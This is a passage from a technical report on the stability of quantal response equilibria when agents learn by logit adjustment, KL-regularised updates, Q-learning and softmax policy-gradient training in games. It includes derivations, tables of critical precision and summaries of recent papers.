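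If drivers move a fraction δ of the way to their softmax response each day, the slope of the update at the even split is 1 − δ − δλ/2. The even split is locally stable when this slope is above −1, which requires δ < 2/(1 + λ/2). At λ = 10, drivers can therefore move any fraction less than a third each day without losing stability, compared with about 6% in rock-paper-scissors.

Both limits are cases of one formula. Suppose the logit response, approximated near a QRE, has an eigenvalue with real part r and imaginary part s. A partial step turns it into 1 − δ + δ(r + is), which has size below 1 when r is below 1 and

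δ < 2(1 − r) / [(1 − r)² + s²].

If r is above 1, no step size meets the condition. The QRE is locally stable when every eigenvalue meets it. The table gives the resulting critical precision in five games.

| Game | δ = 1 (full replacement) | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.01 | Gradual adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 1 | 1.73 | 4.36 | 14.1 | none |
| Rock-paper-scissors, tie pays 0 | 1.73 | 3 | 7.55 | 24.4 | none |
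| Rock-paper-scissors, tie pays 0.5 | 1.66 | 2.46 | 4.21 | 5.68 | 6 |
| Two roads | 2 | 6 | 38 | 398 | none |
| Two-action coordination | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the coordination game, the response pushes play directly away from equilibrium, so the critical precision is 2 at every step size. In rock-paper-scissors with a tie payoff of 0.5, smaller steps raise the critical precision, but only up to 6. In the two zero-sum games, it rises without limit as the steps shrink, but doubling it takes steps about a quarter as large. In the two-road game, halving the step size is enough to double it.

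### An entropy bonus with a KL penalty

Game-playing AI systems often control their step size with a penalty on changing the policy. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence of a new policy π′ from the current policy π is the sum of π′(a)·ln[π′(a)/π(a)] over all actions. Let κ be the weight on this penalty. (κ has nothing to do with the curvature of a potential function, for which Wang uses the same letter.) At each update the agent chooses the π′ that maximises

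expected payoff + T·(entropy of π′) − κ·(KL divergence of π′ from π).

In the closed-form solution, the new probability of action a is proportional to exp[(u(a) + κ ln π(a))/(T + κ)]. With κ = 0 this is the logit response, so the agent fully replaces its old policy. Suppose T = 0.1 and an agent that plays 50:50 finds that Heads is worth 1 more than Tails. At the next update it plays Heads with probability 0.99995 if κ = 0, 0.71 if κ = 1, and 0.52 if κ = 10.

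Taking logarithms shows how the penalty acts as a step size. Up to a constant,

ln π′(a) = (1 − δ)·ln π(a) + δ·λu(a), where δ = T/(T + κ) = 1/(1 + λκ).

The agent moves a fraction δ of the way to its logit response, measured in log-probabilities instead of probabilities. Near a rest point, both measures give the same eigenvalues, so the table above applies. For a fixed κ, the step shrinks as precision rises.

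Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this update in two-player zero-sum games. They prove that play converges to the QRE from nearby starting points if

T(T + 2κ) > ‖R‖²/4,

where R is the payoff matrix and ‖R‖ is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The result follows from the step-size formula. In a zero-sum game every eigenvalue of the logit response is purely imaginary, with size at most λ‖R‖/2, because softmax moves probabilities by at most λ/2 times the change in payoffs. Putting r = 0, s = λ‖R‖/2 and δ = 1/(1 + λκ) into the formula and rearranging gives their condition.

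In matching pennies, ‖R‖ is 2 and the critical precision is κ + √(κ² + 1). This equals 1 at κ = 0, which agrees with Wang's theorem, and rises to about 2.4 at κ = 1 and about 20 at κ = 10. Ota and colleagues confirmed the boundary numerically on a grid of T and κ values. At κ = 1, play converged with T = 0.5 (λ = 2) and cycled with T = 0.3 (λ = 3.3).

The simple condition is exact in matching pennies but stricter than necessary in other games, because softmax reaches its maximum sensitivity only when two actions have probability 50% each. Ota and colleagues also give a version that uses the actual probabilities at the QRE. For rock-paper-scissors, this version requires T(T + 2κ) > 1/3 instead of 3/4, so the critical precision at κ = 1 is about 6.5.

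The theorem extends to two-player games that aren't zero-sum. When both players receive the same payoffs, κ cancels out of the extended condition, leaving only T. A KL penalty can therefore slow down a pair of agents leaving an unstable compromise between two ways of coordinating, but it can't keep them there.

The threshold also disappears in games where players take turns, see everything that has happened and finish within a fixed number of moves. In the last position, the value of each move is fixed, so each update closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap, and the policy there converges for any T above 0 and any κ. The values one move earlier then settle, and so on back to the start. Ota and colleagues prove convergence by this argument and illustrate it with a small counting game, in which the agent learned the positions near the end first. Their board-game agent trains with T = 0.03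 and κ = 0.1, a precision of 33, whereas matching pennies with the same κ would become unstable at a precision of about 1.1.

### A global guarantee at a stricter price

A local theorem does not cover agents who start far from the QRE. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, prove global convergence for an update they call magnetic mirror descent. It has the same KL penalty for leaving the current policy and adds a second KL penalty, with weight T, for being far from a fixed reference policy, the "magnet". If the magnet is the uniform policy, the second penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus, and the update is identical to Ota and colleagues'.

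Their condition for two-player zero-sum games is κT ≥ L², where L is the largest payoff in absolute value. Each update then multiplies the KL divergence between the QRE and the current strategies by at most κ/(T + κ), from any starting point that gives every action positive probability. In the proof, each agent responds to its opponent's old strategy, which causes an error at most proportional to L²/κ², while the entropy bonus pulls the strategies towards the QRE with strength T/κ. The condition makes the pull at least as large as the error.

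In matching pennies, L is 1, so the guarantee holds for λ up to κ, which is about half the true local limit when κ is large.

| KL weight κ | Local limit on λ (Ota and colleagues) | Global guarantee up to λ (Sokota and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | no guarantee |
| 1 | 2.4 | 1 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 |

Ota and colleagues draw a larger contrast because they restate the earlier condition with the spectral norm in place of the largest payoff. Under their restatement, matching pennies would need κT above 4, and the guarantee would stop at λ = κ/4. The substitution matters even more in large games. If each player has 100 actions and every payoff is 1 or −1, L is still 1 but the spectral norm is at least 10. Ota and colleagues' simple condition then requires T(T + 2κ) to exceed a threshold of at least 25, while the global theorem needs only κT ≥ 1. Their claim to cover a wider range of settings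 therefore fails for the simple condition in some games, although their version with the actual QRE probabilities avoids the problem.

In matching pennies, the κ = λ threshold from the global condition is also where deviations near the QRE shrink fastest for a given precision. Even there, they take about 140 updates to halve at λ = 10 and about 14,000 at λ = 100. Higher precision therefore slows convergence, roughly in proportion to λ², as well as reducing stability.

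Sokota and colleagues confirmed the exponential convergence by computing QRE in four games based on positions in the board game Diplomacy, with up to 50 actions per player. They also prove it for sequential games with hidden information, provided that the update acts on whole plans of play. There is no such guarantee when the update is applied separately at each decision, as a learning agent would apply it. With κ set to 10/T, this version still converged in all four games they tested it on, including two small versions of poker.

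### Beyond the threshold

Bielawski and colleagues study the same update as a model of how people learn. Their version is the two-road game with memory. Drivers keep a running score for each road and forget old travel times at a rate that corresponds to δ. At δ = 1, they remember only the last day.

They prove that the critical precision rises as δ falls, which agrees with the table. They also describe what happens when δ is held fixed and the precision is raised well beyond the critical value. Let b be the share of drivers on the first road at the Nash equilibrium. If b lies between (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) and 1/(2 − δ), traffic eventually alternates between two states. If b lies outside that range, the dynamics become chaotic in the sense of Li and Yorke, meaning that there is an uncountable set of starting points, any two of which lead to paths that repeatedly come arbitrarily close but never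 stay together.

Smaller steps delay the instability, but the behaviour that follows can be harder to predict. With b = 0.4, traffic at high precision flips between two states when δ = 0.5 and becomes chaotic when δ = 0.25. In the simulations, the chaos at δ = 0.25 also began at a much higher precision than it did for drivers who forget nothing.

### Softmax Q-learning

After each round, a Q-learning agent moves its estimate Q(a) for the action it played a fraction α of the way towards the payoff that the action earned. A softmax agent then plays a with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/T). If it learned the exact expected payoff of every action in every round, the log-probabilities would follow

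ln x′(a) = (1 − α)·ln x(a) + α·λu(a),

up to a constant. This is the update with the KL penalty, with the learning rate α in place of δ. Under these idealised conditions, Q-learning in matching pennies with α = 0.1 becomes unstable at λ = 4.36, or T = 0.23.

Theorists usually study the limit of a very small learning rate. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, give the continuous-time equation, in which x(a) changes at the rate

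x(a)·[u(a) − ū − T(ln x(a) − average of ln x)],

where ū is the agent's average payoff and the other average is also weighted by x. Without the T term this is the replicator dynamic. The T term pushes probabilities back towards an even spread, and the rest points at which every action has positive probability are exactly the QRE.

Near a QRE this motion is closely related to gradual logit adjustment. Let v(a) be a small deviation in the probability of action a, and let w(a) be the resulting change in its payoff. Under Q-learning the deviation changes at the rate

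P(a)·[w(a) − average of w] − T·v(a),

where P(a) is the probability of a at the QRE. Under gradual adjustment it changes at the rate

λP(a)·[w(a) − average of w] − v(a).

Since λ = 1/T, the first expression is T times the second. If all agents share one T, every eigenvalue is multiplied by the same positive number, so its real part keeps its sign and both rules have the same local critical precision. For example, it is 2 in the coordination game and 6 in rock-paper-scissors with a tie payoff of 0.5. The factor T appears because the equation's unit of time is T/α rounds. If agents have different temperatures, the equation scales each agent's motion by its own T. This changes their relative speeds, so the two thresholds can differ.

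The two rules match only near the QRE. Farther away they follow different paths, so a global theorem for one doesn't automatically hold for the other. Leonardos and colleagues give a separate global proof for weighted zero-sum network games. In these games, each agent plays a two-player game with each of its neighbours, using the same strategy in all of them, and the agents' payoffs sum to zero when each is multiplied by some positive weight. The class excludes games with a bystander who pays the other players' winnings, because the bystander's losses depend on how two other players' choices combine.

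Their proof tracks the weighted sum of the KL divergences between each agent's QRE strategy p and its current strategy x. The agents' influences on one another cancel, as they do in Hofbauer and Hopkins's proof for two players. What remains is a decline at the rate

Σ wₖTₖ·[KL(pₖ, xₖ) + KL(xₖ, pₖ)],

where wₖ is agent k's weight and Tₖ its temperature. Both divergences are positive away from the QRE, so the sum shrinks exponentially, at a rate no slower than the smallest temperature. Q-learning in continuous time therefore converges to a unique QRE at every positive exploration rate, for any number of agents, and the temperatures can differ.

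Convergence to a unique QRE can require every agent to explore, however. Leonardos and colleagues simulate a chain of seven agents in which each wins 1 for matching the next agent and 1 for differing from the previous one, and loses 1 for each failure. A fixed player at one end always chooses Heads, and a fixed player at the other always chooses Tails. This game has infinitely many Nash equilibria. With no exploration, the even-numbered agents settled on a different mix in each of 100 runs. When only agents 1 to 3 explored, agents 4 and 6 still had no consistent outcome. When all seven explored, every run reached the same QRE. In a two-player game similar to matching pennies, though, exploration by one player was enough to stop the cycling.

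Leonardos and colleagues describe this convergence as needing no parameter tuning, which is true in continuous time, but a finite learning rate brings the threshold back. In matching pennies with α = 0.1 and T = 0.2, each round of idealised Q-learning enlarges small deviations from equilibrium by about 3%.

### Getting closer to Nash equilibrium

All of these methods converge to a QRE, where an agent can still gain up to (ln n)/λ by deviating. To close this gap, Leonardos and colleagues propose lowering T slowly towards zero while the agents learn quickly, so that play stays close to the moving QRE and follows it to a Nash equilibrium. Play did so in their two-player example under two cooling schedules.

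With finite steps, the KL weight has to rise as the temperature falls. In matching pennies with κ = 10, play becomes unstable once T falls below about 0.05. Sokota and colleagues therefore lowered the temperature and the step size together.

The other way is to hold T fixed and move the reference policy. With reference policy ρ, the rest point satisfies

π(a) proportional to ρ(a)·exp(λu(a)).

At a Nash equilibrium, all the actions an agent uses earn the same payoff, so multiplying their probabilities by exp(λu(a)) leaves the proportions unchanged. A Nash equilibrium is therefore a rest point at any precision when it is used as the reference. The method starts from a uniform reference, lets play settle, makes the resulting strategies the new reference and repeats.

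The effect appears in the zero-sum game whose QRE Garrido-Merchán traces. At the game's Nash equilibrium, both players choose their first action 40% of the time. The precision stays at λ = 1 throughout.

| Reference policy | Row's probability of first action | Column's probability of first action | Distance from Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.089 |
| First rest point | 0.432 | 0.354 | 0.056 |
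| Second rest point | 0.390 | 0.366 | 0.036 |
| Third rest point | 0.379 | 0.391 | 0.023 |

The strategies spiral inwards, and each time the reference moves, the distance shrinks by a little over a third. Getting equally close with a uniform reference takes a precision of about 5. Full replacement would be unstable in this game even at λ = 1. A KL weight of 1 makes each of the four rest points locally stable, and the weight never has to be increased.

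In practice agents move the reference before play has fully settled. Sokota and colleagues tested a reference that lags behind the current policy in the same four sequential games. The agents' current strategies approached Nash equilibrium both in this variant and in the one with a falling temperature. Both variants performed about as well as counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard method for solving poker, although an improved version of that method did best. According to *NashDreamer* (2026), no known convergence result covers magnetic mirror descent when the reference moves or its weight declines.

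Both approaches add settings to choose. Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, argue that choosing how often the reference moves and how strong the penalty is becomes much harder when the payoffs are unknown or changing. In rock-paper-scissors with slowly drifting payoffs, they found that a method with a moving reference swung widely around the Nash equilibrium.

Their alternative, the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic, has no precision to set because it doesn't use softmax. Each agent shifts probability towards actions that currently earn more than its average payoff, in proportion to the excess. In zero-sum games, the sum of the squared excesses falls until no action does better than average, which happens only at a Nash equilibrium. Zhang and Stella prove that a discrete version with shrinking steps and noisy payoffs ends up near the Nash equilibria, with a remaining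 error bounded in proportion to the noise.

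## Proofs about gradient training: what a softmax neural network changes

The agents in the last section updated their choice probabilities directly from payoffs. A policy network instead uses its weights to compute a score z(a) for each action, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities x(a) proportional to exp(z(a)). Each training step moves the weights in the direction that raises the agent's payoff, without computing a logit response. The network's sharpness, meaning how concentrated its probabilities are, is the accumulated result of these updates.

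### The gradient and where it vanishes

The simplest softmax policy is a table with one adjustable score per action. Raising the score of action a slightly changes the agent's expected payoff at the rate x(a)·[u(a) − ū], where ū is the average payoff, as *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives. An entropy bonus of weight T replaces each payoff u(a) with g(a) = u(a) − T ln x(a). Exact gradient ascent then moves the scores at the rate

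dz(a)/dt = x(a)·[g(a) − average of g].

If every action has positive probability, this motion stops only when all the g(a) are equal. Then u(a) − u(b) = T ln[x(a)/x(b)] for every pair of actions, which is the softmax formula with λ = 1/T. When all agents train this way, the interior rest points are exactly the QRE at λ = 1/T. *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Learning in Stochastic Games* (Geng, Barfuss and colleagues, 2026) finds the same correspondence for actor-critic training, in which one component estimates values and another adjusts the policy.

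Gradient training approaches the rest point differently from logit adjustment because the factor x(a) slows learning about rare actions. With two actions, the probability x of one of them changes at the rate 2x²(1 − x)² times its payoff advantage. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) uses this formula for populations of learning agents. Suppose an action gains a payoff advantage of 1 after an agent has stopped using it. Without an entropy bonus, raising its probability from 1% to 50% takes about 54 units of time, and raising it from 0.1% takes about 506. The replicator dynamic, which lacks one of the x(1 − x) factors, takes 4.6 and 6.9 units for the same changes.

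In multi-agent training, the best action keeps changing, so this delay matters. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes and colleagues, 2019) showed that standard softmax policy gradient can perform poorly even when the environment changes only very mildly, and used the replicator dynamic as a basis for a better update. Geng and colleagues average each action's samples separately, and their equation has the faster replicator form.

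### How the network enters the stability calculation

Let v be the list of small deviations in all agents' action probabilities from a QRE, and let w be the changes in payoffs that these deviations cause. Write P(a) for the probability of action a at the QRE. The gradient for the score of a is then

P(a)·[w(a) − average of w] − T·v(a).

This is T times the rate of gradual logit adjustment, which can be written as T·Jv, where J is the matrix whose eigenvalues determine stability under that adjustment.

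In a table, each score moves by its own gradient. In a network, a push on one score also moves other scores that depend on the same weights. Let G(a, b) measure how far a push on the score of b moves the score of a. It is the inner product of the two scores' gradients with respect to the weights, and researchers call G the neural tangent kernel. The changed scores then change the probabilities through the softmax, which multiplies them by a matrix S. Applied to any list y, S gives P(a)·[y(a) − average of y]. Combining the steps gives

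dv/dt = T·SG·Jv.

With a table instead of a network, G is the identity matrix, so SG reduces to S. Q-learning has no SG factor, so its local thresholds match those of gradual adjustment when all agents share one temperature.

If G has full rank, meaning that the network can move its scores in every direction independently, all the eigenvalues of SG that matter are positive. Even then, the product can be stable when J is not, or unstable when J is stable. In Jordan's three-player game, the critical precision is 2 under gradual adjustment and also when the players train separate tables at the same learning rate. If one player learns ten times as fast as the others, the critical precision rises to about 2.9. Unequal learning rates can only raise it in this game, but sharing weights between agents can lower the critical precision in some games.

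### Zero-sum games are stable for every full-rank network

The following argument is an original derivation from the formula above. Measure a deviation by the smallest squared change in the weights that would produce it, and call this quantity E. If G has full rank, every deviation has a finite E. Under gradient training with entropy weight T, E changes at the rate

2·[v·w − T·Σ v(a)²/P(a)],

where v·w is the sum, over all agents and actions, of each deviation times the payoff change for that action. The matrix SG has dropped out, so the sign of this expression does not depend on the architecture.

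In a two-player zero-sum game, v·w is zero because whatever one player gains from the interaction of the two players' deviations, the other loses. E therefore falls at every T above 0, and small deviations die out. This holds in continuous time whether the players use a table, two separate networks or one network that plays both sides, and their temperatures can differ. In contractive games v·w is zero or negative, so the same conclusion holds.

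Wang's low-precision guarantee also holds locally for full-rank networks. Wang's factor N bounds payoff changes, so v·w is at most N times the squared length of v. The entropy term is at least 2T times that squared length, since softmax changes probabilities by at most λ/2 times a payoff change. When λN is below 2, the entropy term is larger, so no full-rank network can make the QRE unstable in continuous time.

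E describes only small deviations, and G itself changes as the weights move, so this argument does not establish global convergence. Two-player, two-action zero-sum games played by tables are an exception. Let p and q be the players' QRE probabilities of their first actions, and x and y their current ones. The sum of

∫ (s − p)/[s²(1 − s)²] ds, from p to x,

and the corresponding integral from q to y falls along every path and grows without limit towards the edges, so play converges from any mixed starting point.

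At T = 0, the same sum stays constant in matching pennies and the players circle the equilibrium forever. *The evolutionary dynamics of soft-max policy gradient in multi-agent settings* (Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that, without a bonus, softmax policy gradient in self-play preserves the volume of any set of starting points, so it cannot converge in games whose only equilibrium is fully mixed.

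In common-payoff games, gradient training climbs a single function, the shared payoff plus the bonuses, whichever network the agents use. A rest point is stable if it is a strict local maximum of this function and unstable if the function can still rise from there. The choice of network therefore cannot change the critical precision, even if the agents share weights. The choice can affect this precision only in games between the zero-sum and common-payoff extremes.

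### The learning rate

Finite steps bring back a threshold in zero-sum games. In matching pennies, let each player have two scores and let both players update at once with learning rate η. Near 50:50, one update multiplies a deviation by the complex number 1 + (η/2)·(−T ± i). Its squared size is

(1 − ηT/2)² + η²/4,

which is below 1 exactly when η < 4T/(1 + T²). At T = 0 the squared size is 1 + η²/4, so deviations grow at every learning rate.

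For small T, the limit on the learning rate is about 4T, so a higher precision requires a lower learning rate. At η = 0.1 the critical precision is about 40, nearly the same as with a KL weight of 20 in the penalised update of the last section. The limit falls again above T = 1, where a large step on a strong bonus overshoots 50:50.

Stability depends strongly on the order of updates. If the column player updates after the row player and responds to the row player's new policy, the eigenvalues have size 1 − ηT/2 for moderate learning rates, and the stability condition becomes η < 4/(1 + T).

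| Entropy weight T | Precision λ | Limit on η, simultaneous updates | Limit on η, alternating updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.396 | 3.64 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.040 | 3.96 |
| 0 | infinite | none works | none converges |

At T = 0.01, simultaneous updates take about 14,000 steps to halve a deviation even at the best possible learning rate, while alternating updates with η = 1 take about 140. To first order, alternating updates at T = 0 keep deviations from growing but don't shrink them.

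These learning-rate limits apply to tables of scores. If a network's weights move each score k times as far as a table would, and updating one score doesn't change the others, the limits are divided by k. A large network can therefore need a much smaller learning rate than a table.

### One network playing two roles

In self-play, one network often plays both sides and receives its role as part of the input, so what it learns in one role partly carries over to the other. This carryover is locally harmless in an exactly zero-sum game, but can be destabilising in a game that is zero-sum only after rescaling.

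The next example, also this report's own calculation, is a game of matching pennies in which the row player, who wants to match, wins or loses 3 and the column player wins or loses 1. Let r and c be the row and column players' log-odds of Heads, which for each player is the score for Heads minus the score for Tails. Near 50:50, the gradient changes r in proportion to 3c − Tr and c in proportion to −r − Tc.

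With two separate networks, each update changes only its own player's strategy. The eigenvalues have real part −T if the networks learn at the same speed, and the real part stays negative if their speeds differ. The equilibrium is therefore stable at every precision, as the theorem of Hofbauer and Hopkins would suggest for a rescaled zero-sum game.

Now let one network play both roles. Suppose the gradients of r and c with respect to the weights have equal length and correlation 0.5, so that a push on one moves the other half as far. Up to a common factor,

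- r changes at the rate (3c − Tr) + 0.5·(−r − Tc),
- c changes at the rate (−r − Tc) + 0.5·(3c − Tr).

The eigenvalues sum to the coefficient of r in the first line plus the coefficient of c in the second, which is (−T − 0.5) + (1.5 − T) = 1 − 2T. Their product is 0.75·(T² + 3), which is always positive. Both eigenvalues therefore have positive real parts exactly when T is below 0.5, so the critical precision is 2. At T = 0.1, a small deviation grows about 5.7-fold with each turn around the equilibrium.

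The feedback comes from the carry-over. If the column player leans towards Heads, training pushes the row player towards Heads with strength 3, and half of this push carries over to the column player, increasing its lean. If the row player leans towards Heads, training pushes the column player towards Tails, and the carry-over corrects the row player's lean, but only with strength 1. With equal stakes, the two effects cancel. If the column player had the larger stake, positive correlation would make the equilibrium more stable.

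For a correlation ρ, the network is unstable when T is below ρ. Full-rank networks of this kind therefore cannot destabilise the equilibrium at a precision below 1. Instability can arise even when payoffs do not differ. In ordinary matching pennies, weighting the row player's training loss, including its bonus, three times as heavily as the column player's makes the same network unstable below T = 0.25. Normalising each role's rewards separately can also turn a zero-sum game into a rescaled one.

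Natural-gradient methods avoid this by correcting for how the weights map to probabilities. With exact gradients and a full-rank network, they cancel SG and recover the logit-adjustment motion. *Exploiting hidden structures in non-convex games for convergence to Nash equilibrium* (2023) proves convergence for a related correction in games with a monotone structure beneath the network parameters.

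### Many states

Real training environments have many states, such as board positions, and an agent's choice in one state affects which states come next. An action's payoff then includes the value of future play, which depends on the agent's own policy as well as the opponent's. How often each state is visited also changes with the policies, and a network learns little about states that the current policies rarely reach.

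The local zero-sum argument can still hold despite this. Suppose each agent receives its own entropy bonus minus its opponent's, which keeps the game zero-sum. At equilibrium, each policy is the unique best reply to the other. If one agent deviates while the other does not, it loses T times the KL divergence between its new policy and the best reply, weighted by how often the new policy visits each state. This loss replaces the entropy term in the rate for E, and the interactions between the players still cancel. Small deviations therefore die out if the policies reach every state and the network has full rank.

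Training code usually gives each agent a bonus only for its own entropy. In a single-state game, this makes no difference, because neither agent can affect the other's bonus. With many states, an agent can influence how often its opponent reaches states where the opponent gets a large bonus, so the cancellation can be incomplete by an amount proportional to T. The stabilising term is also proportional to T, so lowering T does not determine which is larger.

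Geng and colleagues study a two-state version of matching pennies. The first agent wins by matching in one state and by differing in the other. The state changes whenever the first agent chooses its first action. Without an entropy bonus, play depends on the discount factor, which sets how much agents value future rewards. The policies follow closed loops at a discount factor of 0, wind around a torus at 0.5, and are chaotic at 0.95. With a bonus, simulated paths from ten random starting points all settled at 50:50.

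Their theorem shows that the bonus shrinks volumes of policies, measured in log-probabilities. They consider this a strong stabilising force that typically leads to fixed points. But shrinking volume does not guarantee convergence, because a cycle, like a fixed point, has zero volume. In Jordan's game at λ = 2.5, the eigenvalues of gradual adjustment are −3.5 and 0.25 ± 2.17i. Their sum is −3, so volumes shrink near the equilibrium, but paths still spiral away from it.

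Geng and colleagues also study a two-state prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating costs an agent c and gives the other agent b₁ in a prosperous state or a smaller benefit b₂ in a degraded one. Mutual cooperation leads to the prosperous state, and any defection leads to the degraded one. Without an entropy bonus there are up to three stable outcomes:

- Mutual defection in both states is always stable.
- Cooperation in the prosperous state and defection in the degraded one is stable when the discount factor exceeds c/b₁.
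- Cooperation in both states is stable when it exceeds c/(b₁ − b₂).

In the simulations, a moderate bonus removed mutual defection and led every path to a mostly cooperative outcome, while a very strong bonus made play nearly random. Raising the precision can thus create several attracting outcomes, as in the effort game, but here they depend on how much the agents value the future.

Their equations assume tabular learners, large batches of experience, and value estimates that adapt much faster than the policies. They note that a neural network's learning dynamics would depend on its architecture.

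### Noisy gradients

An agent that learns from samples follows the gradient only on average. In matching pennies, suppose each player updates after a single round using REINFORCE, a standard estimate that multiplies the reward by the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. Near 50:50, each update moves a player's log-odds by η in a random direction, in addition to the average pull. With both players updating at once, the long-run variance of the log-odds is

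η / [T − η(1 + T²)/4].

At T = 0.1 and η = 0.01, each player's probability of Heads varies with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. At η = 0.1, which is below the noiseless stability limit of 0.396, the formula gives about 29 points. The formula assumes small deviations, so this figure is unreliable, but it does mean that play varies widely. A learning rate can therefore be low enough for stability but too high to keep the policy near the QRE. Averaging over a batch of rounds divides the noise term by the batch size.

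Agents with sharp policies also learn unevenly. Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, shows that the length of an update to the scores depends on the probability of the chosen action and on how concentrated the policy is. If an agent plays Heads 99% of the time, an update after Tails is 99 times as long as an update after Heads for the same estimated advantage. Most rounds then barely change the agent's scores, and an occasional round changes them a lot.

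Russell and colleagues model this noise as a continuous random process in a prisoner's dilemma with partner selection. They prove that the process has a stationary distribution, a long-run pattern of policies. They use no entropy bonus, so the result does not give a critical precision, but it shows why a proof about noisy training may have to describe convergence to a distribution instead of a point. According to their review, earlier work on symmetric games added the randomness of exploration to softmax policy gradient and proved stochastic stability under self-play.

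### Rest points that are not equilibria

A softmax table has zero gradient at every deterministic policy, because x(a) is 0 for unused actions and u(a) − ū is 0 for the action in use. Such a policy may be far from a best response. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Decentralized Softmax Gradient Play*, identify these false stationary points as a difficulty for softmax training in Markov potential games, where one function tracks every agent's incentives across many states. Finite scores never produce an exactly deterministic policy, but an agent near one changes its policy very slowly. *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the SoftMax Policy Gradient* (2022) proves that softmax tables still eventually converge to a Nash equilibrium in these games.

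An entropy bonus makes the gradient point away from nearly deterministic policies, because −T ln x(a) grows without limit as x(a) goes to 0. But the softmax gradient also contains the factor x(a), which shrinks faster than the logarithm grows, so the policy still moves away slowly.

A network with too little flexibility has another kind of false rest point, which the bonus does not remove. In the zero-sum game from the first section, both players choose their first action 40% of the time at the Nash equilibrium. Suppose one network plays both roles without being told which one it is playing, so it must use the same probability p of choosing the first action in both. The network can still represent the Nash equilibrium, at p = 0.4. But the row player's advantage from the first action is 5p − 2 and the column player's is 2 − 5p, so the two gradients cancel at every p. The remaining gradient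 comes from the bonus, which moves the network to 50:50 at every T above 0. Either player could then gain 0.25 by changing its strategy while the other's stays fixed. Adding a role input fixes this, but lowering T does not.

### Beyond tables: one agent

A single learning agent has no opponent to cause rotation, so the remaining difficulties come from the softmax and the approximation. *Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) reviews the results for tabular policies. The shortfall from the best policy falls in proportion to 1/t without an entropy bonus and exponentially with one.

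The proof uses a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, in which the squared gradient is at least some constant times the remaining shortfall, so the gradient cannot vanish before the agent reaches the optimum. For softmax tables the constant is proportional to the square of the smallest action probability, so the proof must also show that no probability falls to zero during training. Convergence can still be slow. Chen and colleagues cite a lower bound on the convergence time of standard softmax policy gradient that grows exponentially with the number of states and the planning horizon.

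Chen and colleagues extend exponential convergence to continuous states and actions, for policies whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features. They assume exact gradients, infinitely small steps, and features that can represent every policy's action values exactly, up to a term that depends only on the state. They prove that the weights stay bounded, which keeps the constant in the inequality away from zero. These assumptions don't cover a neural network that learns its own features.

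The theorem also assumes a fixed environment. Garrido-Merchán points out that other agents can be correctly treated as part of the environment only while they are frozen. A proof of this kind can therefore show that an agent finds its logit response to a fixed opponent, but not that several learning agents find a QRE together.

### Beyond tables: two networks

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, prove convergence for two neural networks trained against each other in a zero-sum game. The loss can be a very complicated function of the weights, but it must have a simple form in the networks' outputs. Each player's own part of the loss must be strongly convex in its output (it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere), and the part that links the players must be bilinear, as in a matrix game. This structure is known as hidden convexity.

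Their proof depends on the smallest singular value of each network's Jacobian, the matrix of output gradients with respect to the weights. This corresponds to the full-rank condition on G. If the singular value reaches zero, the network can no longer move its outputs in some direction, and training can stop at a spurious point. The proof has three steps:

1. Random Gaussian initial weights give a wide enough network a well-conditioned Jacobian with high probability.
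2. The Jacobian stays well conditioned within a certain distance of the initial weights.
3. The total distance that training covers is shorter than that, so the condition never fails.

Given these steps, the networks converge exponentially fast to a Nash equilibrium of the regularised game. The theorem requires separate two-layer networks with smooth activation functions, varied training data and a hidden layer whose width grows with the cube of the number of data points. It also requires the players to update alternately, because simultaneous updates can diverge in such games. The matching pennies calculation above shows the same advantage of alternation on a small scale.

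The bound on training time grows with the cube of L/μ, where L measures how fast the gradients can change and μ is the amount of curvature. If all the curvature comes from an entropy-like term, μ is proportional to T, so reducing T tenfold can increase the bound a thousandfold. Without such a term, as in an ordinary matrix game at T = 0, μ is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

The theorem does not directly cover softmax policies. It assumes that the networks have no final softmax and that the loss is strongly convex in their outputs. In a softmax policy, those outputs are the scores that go into the softmax. The entropy bonus levels off at zero as the scores grow in either direction, so it cannot have the required curvature everywhere. The theorem also excludes deep networks, ReLU activations, games with more than two players, and games that are not zero-sum.

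### Approximation error and temperature conditions

A network's value estimates contain errors, and precision determines how much those errors affect its choices. At λ = 10, overestimating an action's advantage by 0.1 raises its probability from 50% to 73%. At λ = 100, the same error raises it to 99.995%.

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) proves that a version of QRE for risk-averse agents changes in proportion to errors in the estimated payoffs, whereas a Nash equilibrium can jump after an arbitrarily small error. The paper uses this to bound the losses of a learning algorithm in games with very large state spaces, with explicit terms for approximation error. Higher precision tightens the main part of the bound but makes the policy more sensitive to errors. The algorithm solves for an equilibrium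 at each state by value iteration, so the result does not cover agents that follow their own gradients.

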